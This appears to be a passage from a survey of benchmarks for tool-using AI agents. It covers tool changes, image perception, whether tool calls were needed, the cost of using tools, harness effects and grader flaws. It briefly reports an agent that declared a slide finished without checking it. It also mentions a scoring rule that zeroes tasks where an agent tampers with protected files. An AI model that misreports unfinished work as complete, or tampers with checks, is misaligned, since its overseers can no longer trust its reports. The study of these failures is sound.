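
### When tools change

Developers rename functions, retire old ones and change the format of results. Benchmarks usually try to keep such changes out. For its Toolathlon runs, Anthropic used saved financial data so that prices would still match the reference answers. It left a few faulty checks unchanged, including one that required the old name of a renamed code repository.

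Drift can sharply lower scores on the tasks it affects. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, revised 28 tasks in May 2026. Scores rose most on tasks where outside changes, unsuitable computing resources or faulty instructions had caused the failures. After the revision, every task had at least one successful run. Such failures are weak evidence of how well an agent adapts, because a task can become impossible when something outside it changes.

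Lv and colleagues tested adaptation directly by changing the tools while keeping the tasks solvable in most conditions. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on map searches and calculations in a sandbox. One learned by imitating example solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and correct format. Both scored close to perfect when the tools stayed the same.

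The researchers then made changes that the agents hadn't seen in training:

- **New names:** A tool got a synonym, an added suffix or a random label such as "Tool_2A3D" in place of its name, with the description still explaining what it did.
- **Misleading names:** A familiar tool kept its name, but its new description told the agent not to use it.
- **New rules:** A tool that used to multiply a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1.
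- **New order:** A tool now needed the output of another tool that used to come after it.
- **New responses:** A tool returned an error, an empty result or a message that an old ID had been replaced.

Renaming tools tests whether the agent reads their descriptions. A person who knows only the old name can still use "Tool_2A3D" if the instructions are clear, but a model that has learned to associate a kind of request with one name may look for the old tool or choose a similar name. The misleading names test for the opposite mistake, in which the agent calls a familiar tool because it missed the instruction that now forbids it.

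Both training methods left the agents worse at handling changed tools. The agent trained on examples tended to rely on memorized names and sequences of calls. The agent trained by reinforcement learning was better at using the tool descriptions but had trouble recognizing when a task had become impossible, which Lv and colleagues attribute to rewards that favored finishing the task. They improved the example-trained agent by adding altered names and unexpected results to its training data.

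Larger models trained on many kinds of tools may depend less on particular tool names. The sandbox also covers only simple map and calculation tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller in products. But the sandbox's near-perfect agents had learned to use one fixed set of tools, and testing them with that same set couldn't show how much they depended on it.

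## What do images and other media add to the difficulty?

A model can copy a number exactly from a customer record because the record arrives as text. When the input is a photo, the model or a tool first has to extract the facts from it, and a mistake at this step produces no error message.

Agents handle images in three ways:

- **A text-only controller** never receives the image. It relies on what tools report about it, such as the words a text reader finds. The controllers in GTA's 2024 runs worked this way.
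- **A multimodal controller** receives the image itself. It can also use tools to crop the image, enlarge it or search for similar ones.
- **A self-checking controller** also has to look at what it has made, such as a slide or an edited photo, and correct it if necessary.

### How one miscount spoils a whole task

*TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a wedding-budget task in which the user supplies a rough floor plan, with one small table and its chairs marked as cancelled, and wants a spreadsheet of the remaining furniture. The hotel charges $25 for a round table, $30 for a rectangular one and $5 for a chair. Gemini 3 Pro opened the sketch but counted 28 chairs instead of 27.

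| Item | Quantity entered | Unit price | Cost entered | Correct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round tables | 2 | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| Rectangular tables | 1 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Chairs | 28 | $5 | $140 | $135 |
| Total | | | $220 | $215 |

Gemini used the right prices, and its formula added up the column correctly. But 28 is as valid an entry as 27, so the only way to catch the miscount was to go back to the sketch and count again.

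Misreading an image can also send a search in the wrong direction. Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTVISTA*, describe a task in which Gemini 3 Pro had to identify a university basketball arena from a photo. It misread an unclear logo on the floor and settled on the University of St. Thomas. It then took ordinary features, such as the roof trusses, as confirmation. The arena belonged to the University of North Carolina, and none of the agent's 11 tool calls corrected the first guess.

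### What a description leaves out

A text-only controller can fail because a tool's description of an image is wrong, as in GTA's egg-box task, or because the description is accurate but omits a detail the task requires.

*MATRIX* (2025) reports the largest effect of removing images. Its agent scored 63.56% on GTA with the image and 8.67% without it, a drop of about 55 points, though the paper's text gives it as nearly 40%. This gap overstates the value of seeing the image, since GPT-4 scored 46.59% in 2024 using only its tools' reports. An agent trained to look at images may never have learned to get the same facts through tools.

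*TAMA* (2025), a study of agents that interpret step-by-step activities, has a better-matched comparison. The tools returned images in one version and captions of those images in the other, and the model that controlled the agent also wrote the captions. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 32B did better with images, while the smaller MiMo-VL 7B did better with captions. Each model relied on its own ability to interpret images in both versions, so the three larger ones apparently lost useful details when they put the images into words.

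Replacing images with captions can also take away tools that need an image. In *MM-ContextFold* (2026), which covers web research with images, captions lowered the score by 16.3 points for a Gemini model and 21.4 points for a Qwen3.5 model. But the agents given captions could search only by text. Agents that worked from descriptions but could still search with the original images lost 6.7 and 9.7 points. More than half of each model's drop with captions may therefore come from losing image search.

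Long tasks raise the same problem for images that the tools create. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) compared a memory that kept only descriptions of these images with one that kept the images for later use. Keeping the images added 3.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Checking the finished product

TOBench has 100 tasks, 67 in customer service and 33 in creative work such as slides and advertisements. The tasks combine documents, images, audio and video. They draw on 27 MCP servers with 324 tools, though the agent gets only the relevant servers and some common utilities for each task. Some tools turn slides, spreadsheets and documents into images so the agent can see how they look. The agent has up to 100 turns.

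Each task has its own grading program with three kinds of check. Format checks cover details such as file and worksheet names. Tool checks confirm that the agent looked something up, and may repeat the search. A vision-language model judges layout and other visual qualities. The agent must pass every check to solve the task and gets no partial credit.

The table shows how many tasks six of the models solved, worked out from the published percentages.

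| Model | Easy (of 39) | Medium (of 38) | Hard (of 23) | All (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 26 | 13 | 2 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 11 | 1 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 9 | 3 | 32 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

Qwen3.5-Plus's lead of nine tasks could be luck in a set of 100. The drop on hard tasks is much clearer and appears for every model in the table. Newer, stronger models would probably score higher.

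People scored 94.0%, but Liu, Dong and colleagues don't describe how they measured this, including who the people were, how long they had or whether they used the same tools as the models. A person who can drag a signature into place with a mouse has an easier job than an agent that has to supply coordinates. The 62-point gap between people and Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore reflect a difference in tools as well as in ability.

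The task set also leaves out some real difficulties. The researchers started with about 200 usable cases but kept only 100, because some tools weren't reliable enough to complete the others. GTA's filter had a similar effect.

In one failed run, an agent made a slide but never looked at it. A hotel manager wanted a welcome slide for a boy's tenth birthday, with a picture of him as an astronaut. The agent generated the picture, viewed it and correctly judged it suitable. It then placed the title, greeting, picture and logo on the slide using numerical coordinates. To check the result, it extracted the slide's text, listed its objects and confirmed that the file existed. It never rendered the slide, on which some elements overlapped. The extracted text even included the template's placeholder "Welcome Title", but the agent declared the slide finished.

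A model can look at its edited image and still fail to correct it. In another task, Qwen3.5-Plus had to place two signatures on a scanned lease. It adjusted their size and position from turn 5 to turn 40. In the final image, the landlord's signature still covered a label, and the tenant's was far from its line and hid part of the footer.

Audio and video also require a model to find the right moment. MiniMax M2.5 had to report on a video of a courier who threw a customer's food. It looked at frames about ten seconds apart, missed the throw and concluded that there was no evidence of aggression. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to save the screenshot of working hours that appeared while a speaker gave his first reason for disliking a job. It transcribed the speech correctly but saved a frame from the 40-second mark, which showed an unrelated outdoor scene.

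### Small details in everyday photos

AgentVista's 209 tasks use 308 images, mostly ordinary photos, screenshots and diagrams. The controller sees the images directly and has four tools: web search, image search, a page reader and a code interpreter that can also edit images. One task shows a shelf of beers, and the agent has to read the labels and look up the beers' strengths to find the German beer with the most alcohol per can.

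Su and colleagues started with more than 300,000 images. They kept tasks that needed at least two types of tool and removed those that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. People with relevant expertise took about 30 minutes per task. An agent can use up to 30 turns, and GPT-4.1 judges whether its short final answer matches the reference.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 27.3%, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with 24.4% each. Gemini 3 Pro solved 36.8% of the tasks with several images and 23.7% of those with one. Most of the other models also did better with several images. A second image can show a detail missing from the first, but the two groups contain different tasks, so these scores don't show that adding an image helps.

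Removing tools had different effects on two models.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.3 | 17.7 |
| Search and page reading only | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Image processing only | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| None | 18.2 | 13.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved only about two more tasks when image processing was added to search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about nine more. In failed runs, agents could often zoom in on the right area but still couldn't make out a blurry or subtle detail, which may be one reason cropping doesn't help more. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether a model needed the tools it used in a task it solved.

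### Following a pointing finger

In AgentVista, the user's written question usually makes clear what to look for. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that depend on gestures in a video. For example, a shopper wearing smart glasses might ask about "this wine" while pointing at a shelf.

EgoBench has 1,590 tasks and 108 tools. The tasks are based on 68 first-person videos of 10 to 30 seconds each, set in shops, kitchens, restaurants, warehouses and homes. The videos show which object the user means, but a database holds other necessary facts, such as an item's nutritional content or country of origin.

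In one example, the user asks the agent to check whether the wine in a video costs more than $100 and, if it does, to add the cheapest sweet wine from the same country to the cart. An agent that identifies the neighboring bottle instead will look up the wrong price and perhaps the wrong country, so it can add the wrong wine even if it carries out every later step correctly.

A run passes only if it contains all the required tool calls and leaves the database in the correct state. The researchers tested eight models in three modes. In the easy mode, a simulated user reveals the request gradually. In the hard mode, the user is impatient and adds irrelevant remarks. In the static mode, the user gives the whole request at once.

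Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 36.2% in the easy mode, 27.0% in the hard mode and 41.6% in the static mode, for an average of 35.0%. The next best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, averaged 22.2%. Replacing the model that played the user changed Gemini's average by less than two points.

Some models did much worse in the static mode than in the easy mode. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, fell from 24.8% to 8.3%. In the easy mode, the user splits the task into smaller requests and can object when the agent describes the wrong item. The agent can then correct a perception error that would go unnoticed in a single-message task.

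### Cropping, rotating and enhancing

Other benchmarks test whether a model can edit an image to see it better. One of them, TIR-Bench, has 13 task categories, including image enhancement and visual puzzles, according to *SkillRubric* (2026). Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* requires models to crop, edit or enhance images to find important details. One question in the dataset, published by Scale AI, is how many steel bars a drawing of a concrete beam shows and what their total cross-sectional area is. If all the bars are the same size, a model that missed one of six would calculate an area a sixth too small.

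*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without tools. It has 680 questions about images, many of them rotated, hazy or dark. Models can use 32 operations from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, either by writing code or by calling ready-made functions. The reference solutions take five steps on average.

| Model | No tools (%) | Writing code (%) | Ready-made functions (%) |
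|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44.4 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46.5 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.7 | 34.9 |

The tools added 4 to 10 points for the first four models and slightly lowered the fifth model's score. About 79% of the questions are multiple-choice, so guessing probably accounts for part of every score.

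How much writing code helps depends on how precise the image operation has to be. Code raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on reading degraded text from 54% to 74%, but lowered its counting score from 42% to 36%. Counting scores also fell with code for three of the other six proprietary models. A rotated sign becomes readable even if the code turns it only roughly upright. But counting objects with image-processing code can require exact settings for color, brightness and size, and a poor setting can merge two objects or split one.

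Choosing the right tools is only part of the problem. Three models scored only slightly higher when given the names of the correct tools for each question. They still had to work out the right order and settings and interpret the results. In one failed run, a model drew circles and lines where it guessed the objects were, without measuring their positions. In another, it accepted a tool's output without comparing it with the original image.

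Extra calls didn't make up for this. GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2 calls per question with the ready-made functions, but only 2.2 of them contributed to its final answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 1.9 calls and scored ten points higher.

### How much of the difficulty is perception?

Perception is a leading cause of failure in AgentVista, EgoBench and TOBench, but the three research teams labeled errors differently, so their categories can't be added together or read as a percentage of the difficulty.

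For AgentVista, Gemini 3 Flash read the records of failed runs from four models and gave each run one error label. The most common label for all four models was misidentifying something in an image, followed by stating facts that neither the images nor the sources supported. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 21% of the benchmark's tasks, so it may have mislabeled some of the other models' errors.

Perception errors are also hard to separate from execution errors. In one AgentVista task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote code to separate the 35 pieces of a jigsaw puzzle in a photo. The code found only 24, and the agent couldn't continue. Su and colleagues classify this as a tool failure, but the code failed at a visual task. If the model had missed the same pieces while looking at the photo without code, the mistake would have been a perception error.

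EgoBench uses fixed rules instead of a model. The program checks each failed run for five problems in order and assigns the first one it finds:

1. The tool calls have the wrong format.
2. The agent didn't look up the correct object from the video.
3. The agent used a made-up user ID.
4. At least one required call is missing.
5. The agent made all the required calls but left the database in the wrong state.

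The second problem counts as a perception error and the fourth as a logic error, the two most common categories. Because the checks are applied in order, a run with both problems counts only as a perception error, which raises perception's share. Planning mistakes can also be counted as perception errors. If an agent recognizes the wine but forgets to look up its price, it may fail the second check even though it saw the video correctly.

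In the published scores, averaged over the three modes, Gemini 3.1 Pro made all the required calls in 43.9% of runs and passed in 35.0%. About 86% of its failed runs therefore lacked at least one required call. A call could be missing because the model looked up the wrong object or because it skipped a step, and the scores don't separate these causes.

TOBench's researchers sorted the errors by hand and found that wrong tool choices and wrong arguments were the most widespread problems across all the models. The stronger models made fewer of these basic mistakes, and their remaining errors were mostly in perception and in checking the final result. A benchmark's main source of difficulty can therefore change as models improve.

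Score differences between EgoBench's settings also suggest that perception matters. The eight models averaged 22.9% in homes, where objects are familiar and easy to tell apart, but 13.3% in cluttered warehouses and 9.1% in restaurants. Restaurant tasks have dense menus and similar-looking dishes, but they also involve allergies, nutrition and personal preferences, so either the visual difficulty or these other demands could explain the lower score.

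None of these comparisons replaces the images with a correct description and keeps everything else the same. The caption experiments come closest, but models wrote the captions and may have introduced errors. EgoBench's annotators recorded the important visual facts for each task, so researchers could give agents those facts in words and measure how much scores rise. The gain would probably be smaller than the number of perception labels suggests, because some of those runs also contain a logic error that the program never reached.

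## Does a tool call in a solved task show that the tool was needed?

*With Tools or Because of Tools?*, a June 2026 study, gives an example in which an agent has to identify the material of a glove in a photo of street food. The agent writes and runs a few lines of Python, then answers. But the code only loads the photo and displays it again, without cropping or enlarging anything. A model without tools answers correctly from the same photo on its first try.

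A tool call in a run that ends in a correct answer doesn't show that the tool helped. To learn whether the agent needed the tool, researchers have to run the task again without it.

### The same agents without tools

The study tests two small open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, on 15 benchmarks covering real-world photos, text in images, charts and mathematics. Both see the image directly and use tools by writing code, for instance to crop the image or do a calculation.

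The researchers compared each agent with the same agent given a prompt that forbids code, and with a separate model that also sees the images but was trained to reason only in words. The separate model's training examples came from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, and a larger model rewrote them to remove the tool calls.

Forbidding code lowered some scores and raised others. DeepEyesV2's score fell from 41.5% to 33.1% on TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning about photos, and from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, a test with questions about charts. But its score rose from 37.8% to 43.1% on WeMath, a mathematics test. Thyme's score changed most on MathVerse, another mathematics test, where it fell from 47.3% to 41.6%.

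At least one of the two tool-free alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. These figures are higher than a single attempt would give, because they combine attempts by two different models. The results for each benchmark imply that the same agent without code solved about 85% of these problems for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme.

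Thyme's figure is also weak evidence about tool calls, because Thyme called a tool on only 804 of roughly 28,000 problems even though tools were available. DeepEyesV2 is the better test because it called a tool on practically every problem.

### What the calls changed

For each problem where an agent called a tool, the researchers compared its result with the one it got without code. There are four possible outcomes.

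| Outcome | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2 (%) | Thyme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success preserved | right | right | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Failure unrepaired | wrong | wrong | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Error corrected | wrong | right | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Error introduced | right | wrong | 9.4 | 4.0 |

Corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. For Thyme, the difference between 4.5% and 4.0% is about four problems.

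The overall rates don't show the differences between tasks. With tools, DeepEyesV2 corrected errors on 19.3% of TreeBench problems and introduced them on 10.9%. On ChartQA, it corrected errors on 8.8% of problems and introduced them on 3.8%. On WeMath, it introduced errors on more problems (13.0%) than it corrected (9.4%).

A tool call can introduce an error by returning a false result that the model then accepts. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 calls in which the tool's output was wrong and the model had the right answer beforehand. In 43 of them, the model switched to a wrong answer.

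A call that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful, because it checks an answer that might have been wrong. Tools can also shorten the work. On the mathematics tests, DeepEyesV2 wrote about 600 tokens (word fragments) per problem with tools and 850 without. On photos, however, it wrote about 360 with tools and 80 without.

The researchers also had a model read the runs and pick out those in which a tool supplied new, correct information that the agent used. Human reviewers checked 40% of the model's labels and broadly agreed with them. Without code, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems in its selected runs, and Thyme solved 79.4% of those in its own. An informative call was therefore often unnecessary, although DeepEyesV2 failed about 40% of these problems without tools.

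### Keeping only the call or only its result

In a further test, the researchers edited the recorded runs before the model wrote its final answer. In one version they kept the tool call but blanked out its result, and in the other they removed the call but kept the result.

DeepEyesV2 did better with only the call than with only the result. On ChartQA it scored 88.1% with the full record, 87.1% with only the call and 80.2% with only the result. On MathVerse the corresponding scores were 52.2%, 48.0% and 40.2%.

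These results fit an argument in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) that a call's value may be largely independent of what the tool returns. To write code that crops a chart or adds two numbers, a model first has to decide where to look or which numbers to add, and that decision may be most of what the task requires. But a model trained on records that include both calls and results is also unused to seeing a result without its call, which could explain some of the lower scores.

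Thyme called tools so rarely that we can learn little from the test about its tool use, but its results do show how much scores vary by chance. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, Thyme never called a tool, so there was nothing to edit. Its score still varied, from 48.3% in the normal run to 50.6% in the call-only run and 47.2% in the result-only run. Across the mathematics and logic tests, Thyme called a tool on fewer than 1% of problems, yet 10% to 11% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Many of the errors corrected or introduced in DeepEyesV2's answers could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

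### Models that gain more from zooming in

Other models benefit more from tools. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. It also tested a version in which every crop came from a random part of the image. The table gives results for four of the models on V\*, a test of small details in photos, and VisualProbe, a harder test of the same kind.

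| Model | V\*, no tool (%) | V\*, normal crops (%) | V\*, random crops (%) | VisualProbe, no tool (%) | VisualProbe, normal crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 36.9 | 48.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Mini-o3 gained 21 points on VisualProbe, while DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2, gained nothing on either test. Random crops made no difference to DeepEyes, so the content of its crops apparently had little effect on its answers.

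Random crops sharply lowered Mini-o3's score on V\*, but that doesn't show that the model needed the real ones, because it scored 82.3% with no crops. In many runs with random crops, it flagged the crop as wrong and kept calling the tool until it reached the call limit. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced a final answer, so a misleading tool can cause errors on questions that the model would have answered correctly without it.

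For Qwen3-VL-8B, about a fifth of the runs on V\* accounted for the whole gain. In these runs, the model wasn't already almost certain of the right answer, at least one crop moved it toward that answer, and the model stopped calling the tool in time. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide which crops had helped.

Thyme appears in both studies, but the results disagree. On V\* and two tests of high-resolution photos, its scores with tools differ by at most 1.3 points between the studies. Its scores without tools are about four points lower in the study by Wang, Peng and colleagues, so the tool seems to add three to five points there and almost nothing in the other study. The studies replaced the tool with different prompts, which is probably why their results disagree. A score without tools partly measures how well the model performs with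 the replacement prompt.

A third kind of comparison, between a model before and after training with tools, can overstate how much the tool helps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models to crop and zoom and tested them with and without the tool during training. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. The training mainly reduced errors the tool caused, and did less to help the models fix mistakes they made without it.

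But training without tools doesn't always work as well. In *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025), an agent that learned to select visual tools beat a model trained to reason without them by 1.9 points on ChartQA and by 8.9 points on a version with unfamiliar kinds of charts.

### When tools make a task harder

Using tools can also lower scores. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call this loss the "tool-use tax" in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026). They tested three models on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, mostly with related but useless text added. The models either reasoned in words or used a calculator, and two intermediate conditions separated the effect of the format from the effect of the tool.

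| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 90.7 | 91.4 | 85.4 |
| Tool-calling format, but no tools | 86.8 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| Calls to a dummy tool that does nothing | 48.8 | 50.9 | 30.6 |
| Calls to a working calculator | 76.6 | 75.8 | 52.1 |

The researchers treat the drop from the second row to the third as the harm done by the calling procedure, and the rise from the third to the fourth as the benefit of the calculator. This probably overstates both effects, because a model that hands its calculations to a dummy tool loses the results as well as the time. Comparing the first and last rows is safer, and shows a loss of 14 to 33 points.

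On what appear to be the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, so the added text doesn't explain the loss. In about half of its failures with the calculator, the model made too few successful calculations to finish the problem.

The calculator also rarely helped GPT-4.1-mini solve problems it couldn't solve without it. The model got 780 problems right with the working calculator but wrong with the dummy, and it solved 95.4% of those with plain reasoning.

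The loss was much smaller on HotPotQA, where the models answered questions by combining facts from several passages. Using tools lowered each model's score by less than 2.5 points. The tools searched and read passages that the models already had, so they couldn't add much here either. GPT-4.1-mini is an older model and the other two are open models of modest size, so the loss may be smaller for current models.

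### Tasks that require a tool

In nearly all of these tests, the prompt or image already contains the information the model needs, so a tool can only help it see or calculate better. Tests that depend on facts from outside the prompt or image give very different results.

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 8-billion-parameter model with no tools and then with cropping, image search and text search. The first three tests in the table require facts from outside the image, and the last two cover details inside it.

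| Test | Tasks | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 171 | 14.6 | 63.7 | 86 | 2 |
| HR-MMSearch | 305 | 4.3 | 33.4 | 94 | 5 |
| InfoSeek | 500 | 25.6 | 56.8 | 173 | 17 |
| V\* | 191 | 86.9 | 90.6 | 11 | 4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 500 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 44 | 35 |

The model had failed without tools on 79% of the MMSearch tasks it solved with them, compared with only 11% for HR-Bench 4K. A solved search task is therefore much better evidence that the model needed its tools than a solved task about a detail in a photo.

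Larger models also scored low on the search questions without tools. GPT-5 scored 38.0% on MMSearch, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.8%. Long and colleagues didn't run these models with tools, so the scores don't show how much tools would help each one.

A search can also become unnecessary as models are trained on more recent data. One MMSearch question is when the game *Stray* came out on the Nintendo Switch. A model trained in 2026 may be able to give the answer, November 19, 2024, without searching. Newer models also interpret images more accurately, which is probably why Gemini 3 Pro could solve some AgentVista tasks without tools while Gemini 2.5 Pro could not.

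A task that needs a search may not need every search the agent makes. One version of the 8-billion-parameter agent found the *Stray* release date with its first search and then ran eight more.

Tasks that change an outside system don't need a tool-free baseline. An agent can't issue one of SafeActBench's refunds by reasoning alone, so a successful refund shows that the agent needed the refund tool. It doesn't show that every earlier lookup was necessary.

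GAIA's tool-free baseline dates from 2023, when GPT-4 scored less than a third as high without tools as with plugins on Levels 1 and 2. Some success without tools is expected, since Mialon and colleagues describe Level 1 questions as generally requiring no tools or at most one. A current model would probably answer more of the questions from memory than GPT-4 did.

The 2024 GTA results and the newer GTA comparison in *ReGRPO* cover only agents with tools, so they can't show how many of the solved tasks needed a tool. That number would depend on the controller, because a text-only controller can't see GTA's images. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about another set of image questions, which a text-only model without a visual tool can answer only from general knowledge.

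In 95 of GTA's tasks, the reference solution reads text or counts objects and then calculates. A multimodal controller might do all of this without a tool call, for example by counting the eggs in a carton and doing the division itself. The 57 image-generation queries require a tool, and GTA's rule for search questions was meant to ensure that those questions require one too. Running GPT-5 on the 95 tasks without tools would show how many of them still test tool use.

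## How much of a low score comes from the harness, the grader or the task set?

GPT-4o scored 41.52% on GTA in the original harness and 57.1% in a later setup, so a GTA score doesn't measure the model alone. The harness can keep a capable model from finishing a task. The grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The designers also decide how many tasks to include and how hard to make them.

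### GTA-2's long workflows

GTA-2, Wang and colleagues' April 2026 extension of GTA, also measures the harness. It keeps the original 229 tasks and adds GTA-Workflow, which has longer tasks in areas such as data analysis, teaching, planning and marketing. These tasks require the agent to deliver a finished piece of work, and there is no single correct answer to compare it with.

The grader instead splits the goal into smaller goals, and keeps splitting those until it can check each one. A sales report, for example, might split into a chart and a summary, and the chart into correct figures and readable labels. The best models succeeded on only 14.39% of the workflows.

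Agent products such as Manus and OpenClaw completed substantially more of the work than agents in the default harness, which is a much simpler ReAct loop. The sample configuration that Wang and colleagues published with the code stops the agent after ten turns. If the official runs used the same limit, some agents may have run out of turns. Agents also did better when they got feedback based on the checkpoints, so they could apparently do some of the missing work once they knew what it was.

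The comparison with products doesn't isolate the harness's effect, though. GTA-2 can score a closed product only on its final output, and the product may use a different model from those tested in the default harness.

### One model in seven harnesses

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran the same models in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. They tested ten models on 274 general office and software tasks, and seven of those models on 26 multimodal tasks. Every harness got the same files and a limit of 150 turns, but kept its own prompts, tools and error handling.

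Each task has three to seven parts, called modules. Software checks the final files and records, without a language model as judge, and calculates:

score = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x is 1 if a module passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. The factor g is normally 1 but drops to 0 if the agent does something forbidden, such as tampering with a protected file. In one data-cleaning task, an agent passed everything except a reporting module with a weight of 0.21, so it scored 0.79.

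The table gives each model's lowest and highest results on the general tasks. Full credit means that the agent passed every module.

| Model | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Lowest full-credit rate (%) | Highest full-credit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 23.0 (Claude Code) | 32.1 (Hermes) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 69.5 (Claude Code) | 20.4 (OpenCode) | 26.3 (OpenClaw) |
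| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 22.3 (Codex) | 35.8 (OpenCode) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 25.2 (Claude Code) | 32.9 (OpenCode) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 21.5 (OpenCode) | 26.6 (Codex) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 17.2 (Nanobot) | 33.2 (OpenCode) |

Changing the harness moved the average score by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen. The eight strongest models differ by only 4.9 points when averaged over all seven harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol in Nanobot scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna in each of the other six harnesses, although Sol costs 20 times as much per input token.

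Much of this spread comes from Nanobot, which had the lowest score for six of the ten models. Without it, the spread for five of the eight strongest models shrinks to between 2.6 and 4.1 points. Each combination ran only once, so some of the remaining differences are probably due to chance. Choosing one of the better harnesses over another would usually change the average score modestly.

The spread was larger on the multimodal tasks, which are more like GTA's. Kimi scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only 26 tasks, but it is too large to dismiss.

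### Can we separate the harness from the model?

No harness was best for every model, so there is no fixed correction that would turn a score from one harness into a score from another. Yao and colleagues measured how far each pairing departed from what the model's and the harness's averages would predict:

predicted score = model average + harness average − overall average

The predicted score for Qwen in Goose, based on the published scores, is about 50. The actual score was 25.9, so about 24 points of the loss are specific to that combination of model and harness.

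The run records show part of the reason. Goose gave the model a command line and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. Qwen kept calling "read" or "read_file" anyway, while other models in Goose read the files through the command line. Qwen made 69 calls to unavailable tools in 33 of the 261 runs that the researchers inspected (about 13%). Both the harness and the model contributed to these errors, because Goose could have offered the missing tool and Qwen could have used the command line. The errors affected too few runs to account for the whole loss. In other runs, Qwen worked out the main decisions but never wrote the plan or files that the task required.

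The harness is more clearly at fault in some Nanobot runs. To save space, Nanobot replaces older parts of a conversation with short notices. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it replaced tool results before they reached the model. The model could then only repeat the call or go on without the information.

Time limits have a similar effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The model timed out in 18.2% of runs in one and 7.9% in the other. The harness with fewer timeouts also used nearly ten times as much input text at the median, so it cost more to run.

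Gains can be much larger when the harness supplies expertise as well as a better loop. In *StructureClaw* (2026), a test of structural engineering work, success rose from 22.0% to 82.9% when models used an automatic workflow built for the field instead of a generic one. The generic setup produced the required type of file 87.0% of the time, but the structure described in the file was usually wrong. The OpenClaw harness did about as well as the specialized one when it had the same engineering functions. Most of the 61-point gain therefore probably came from those functions, rather than from ability that the generic harness had hidden.

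### Right answers marked wrong, and wrong answers marked right

GTA's phrase lists can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In the egg-box task, "a pair of boxes" is correct but fails because it contains neither "2" nor "two." A wrong answer such as "One box is enough, so you don't need 2" passes. In the graphics-card task, "$1,797" would fail if the list contained only "1797."

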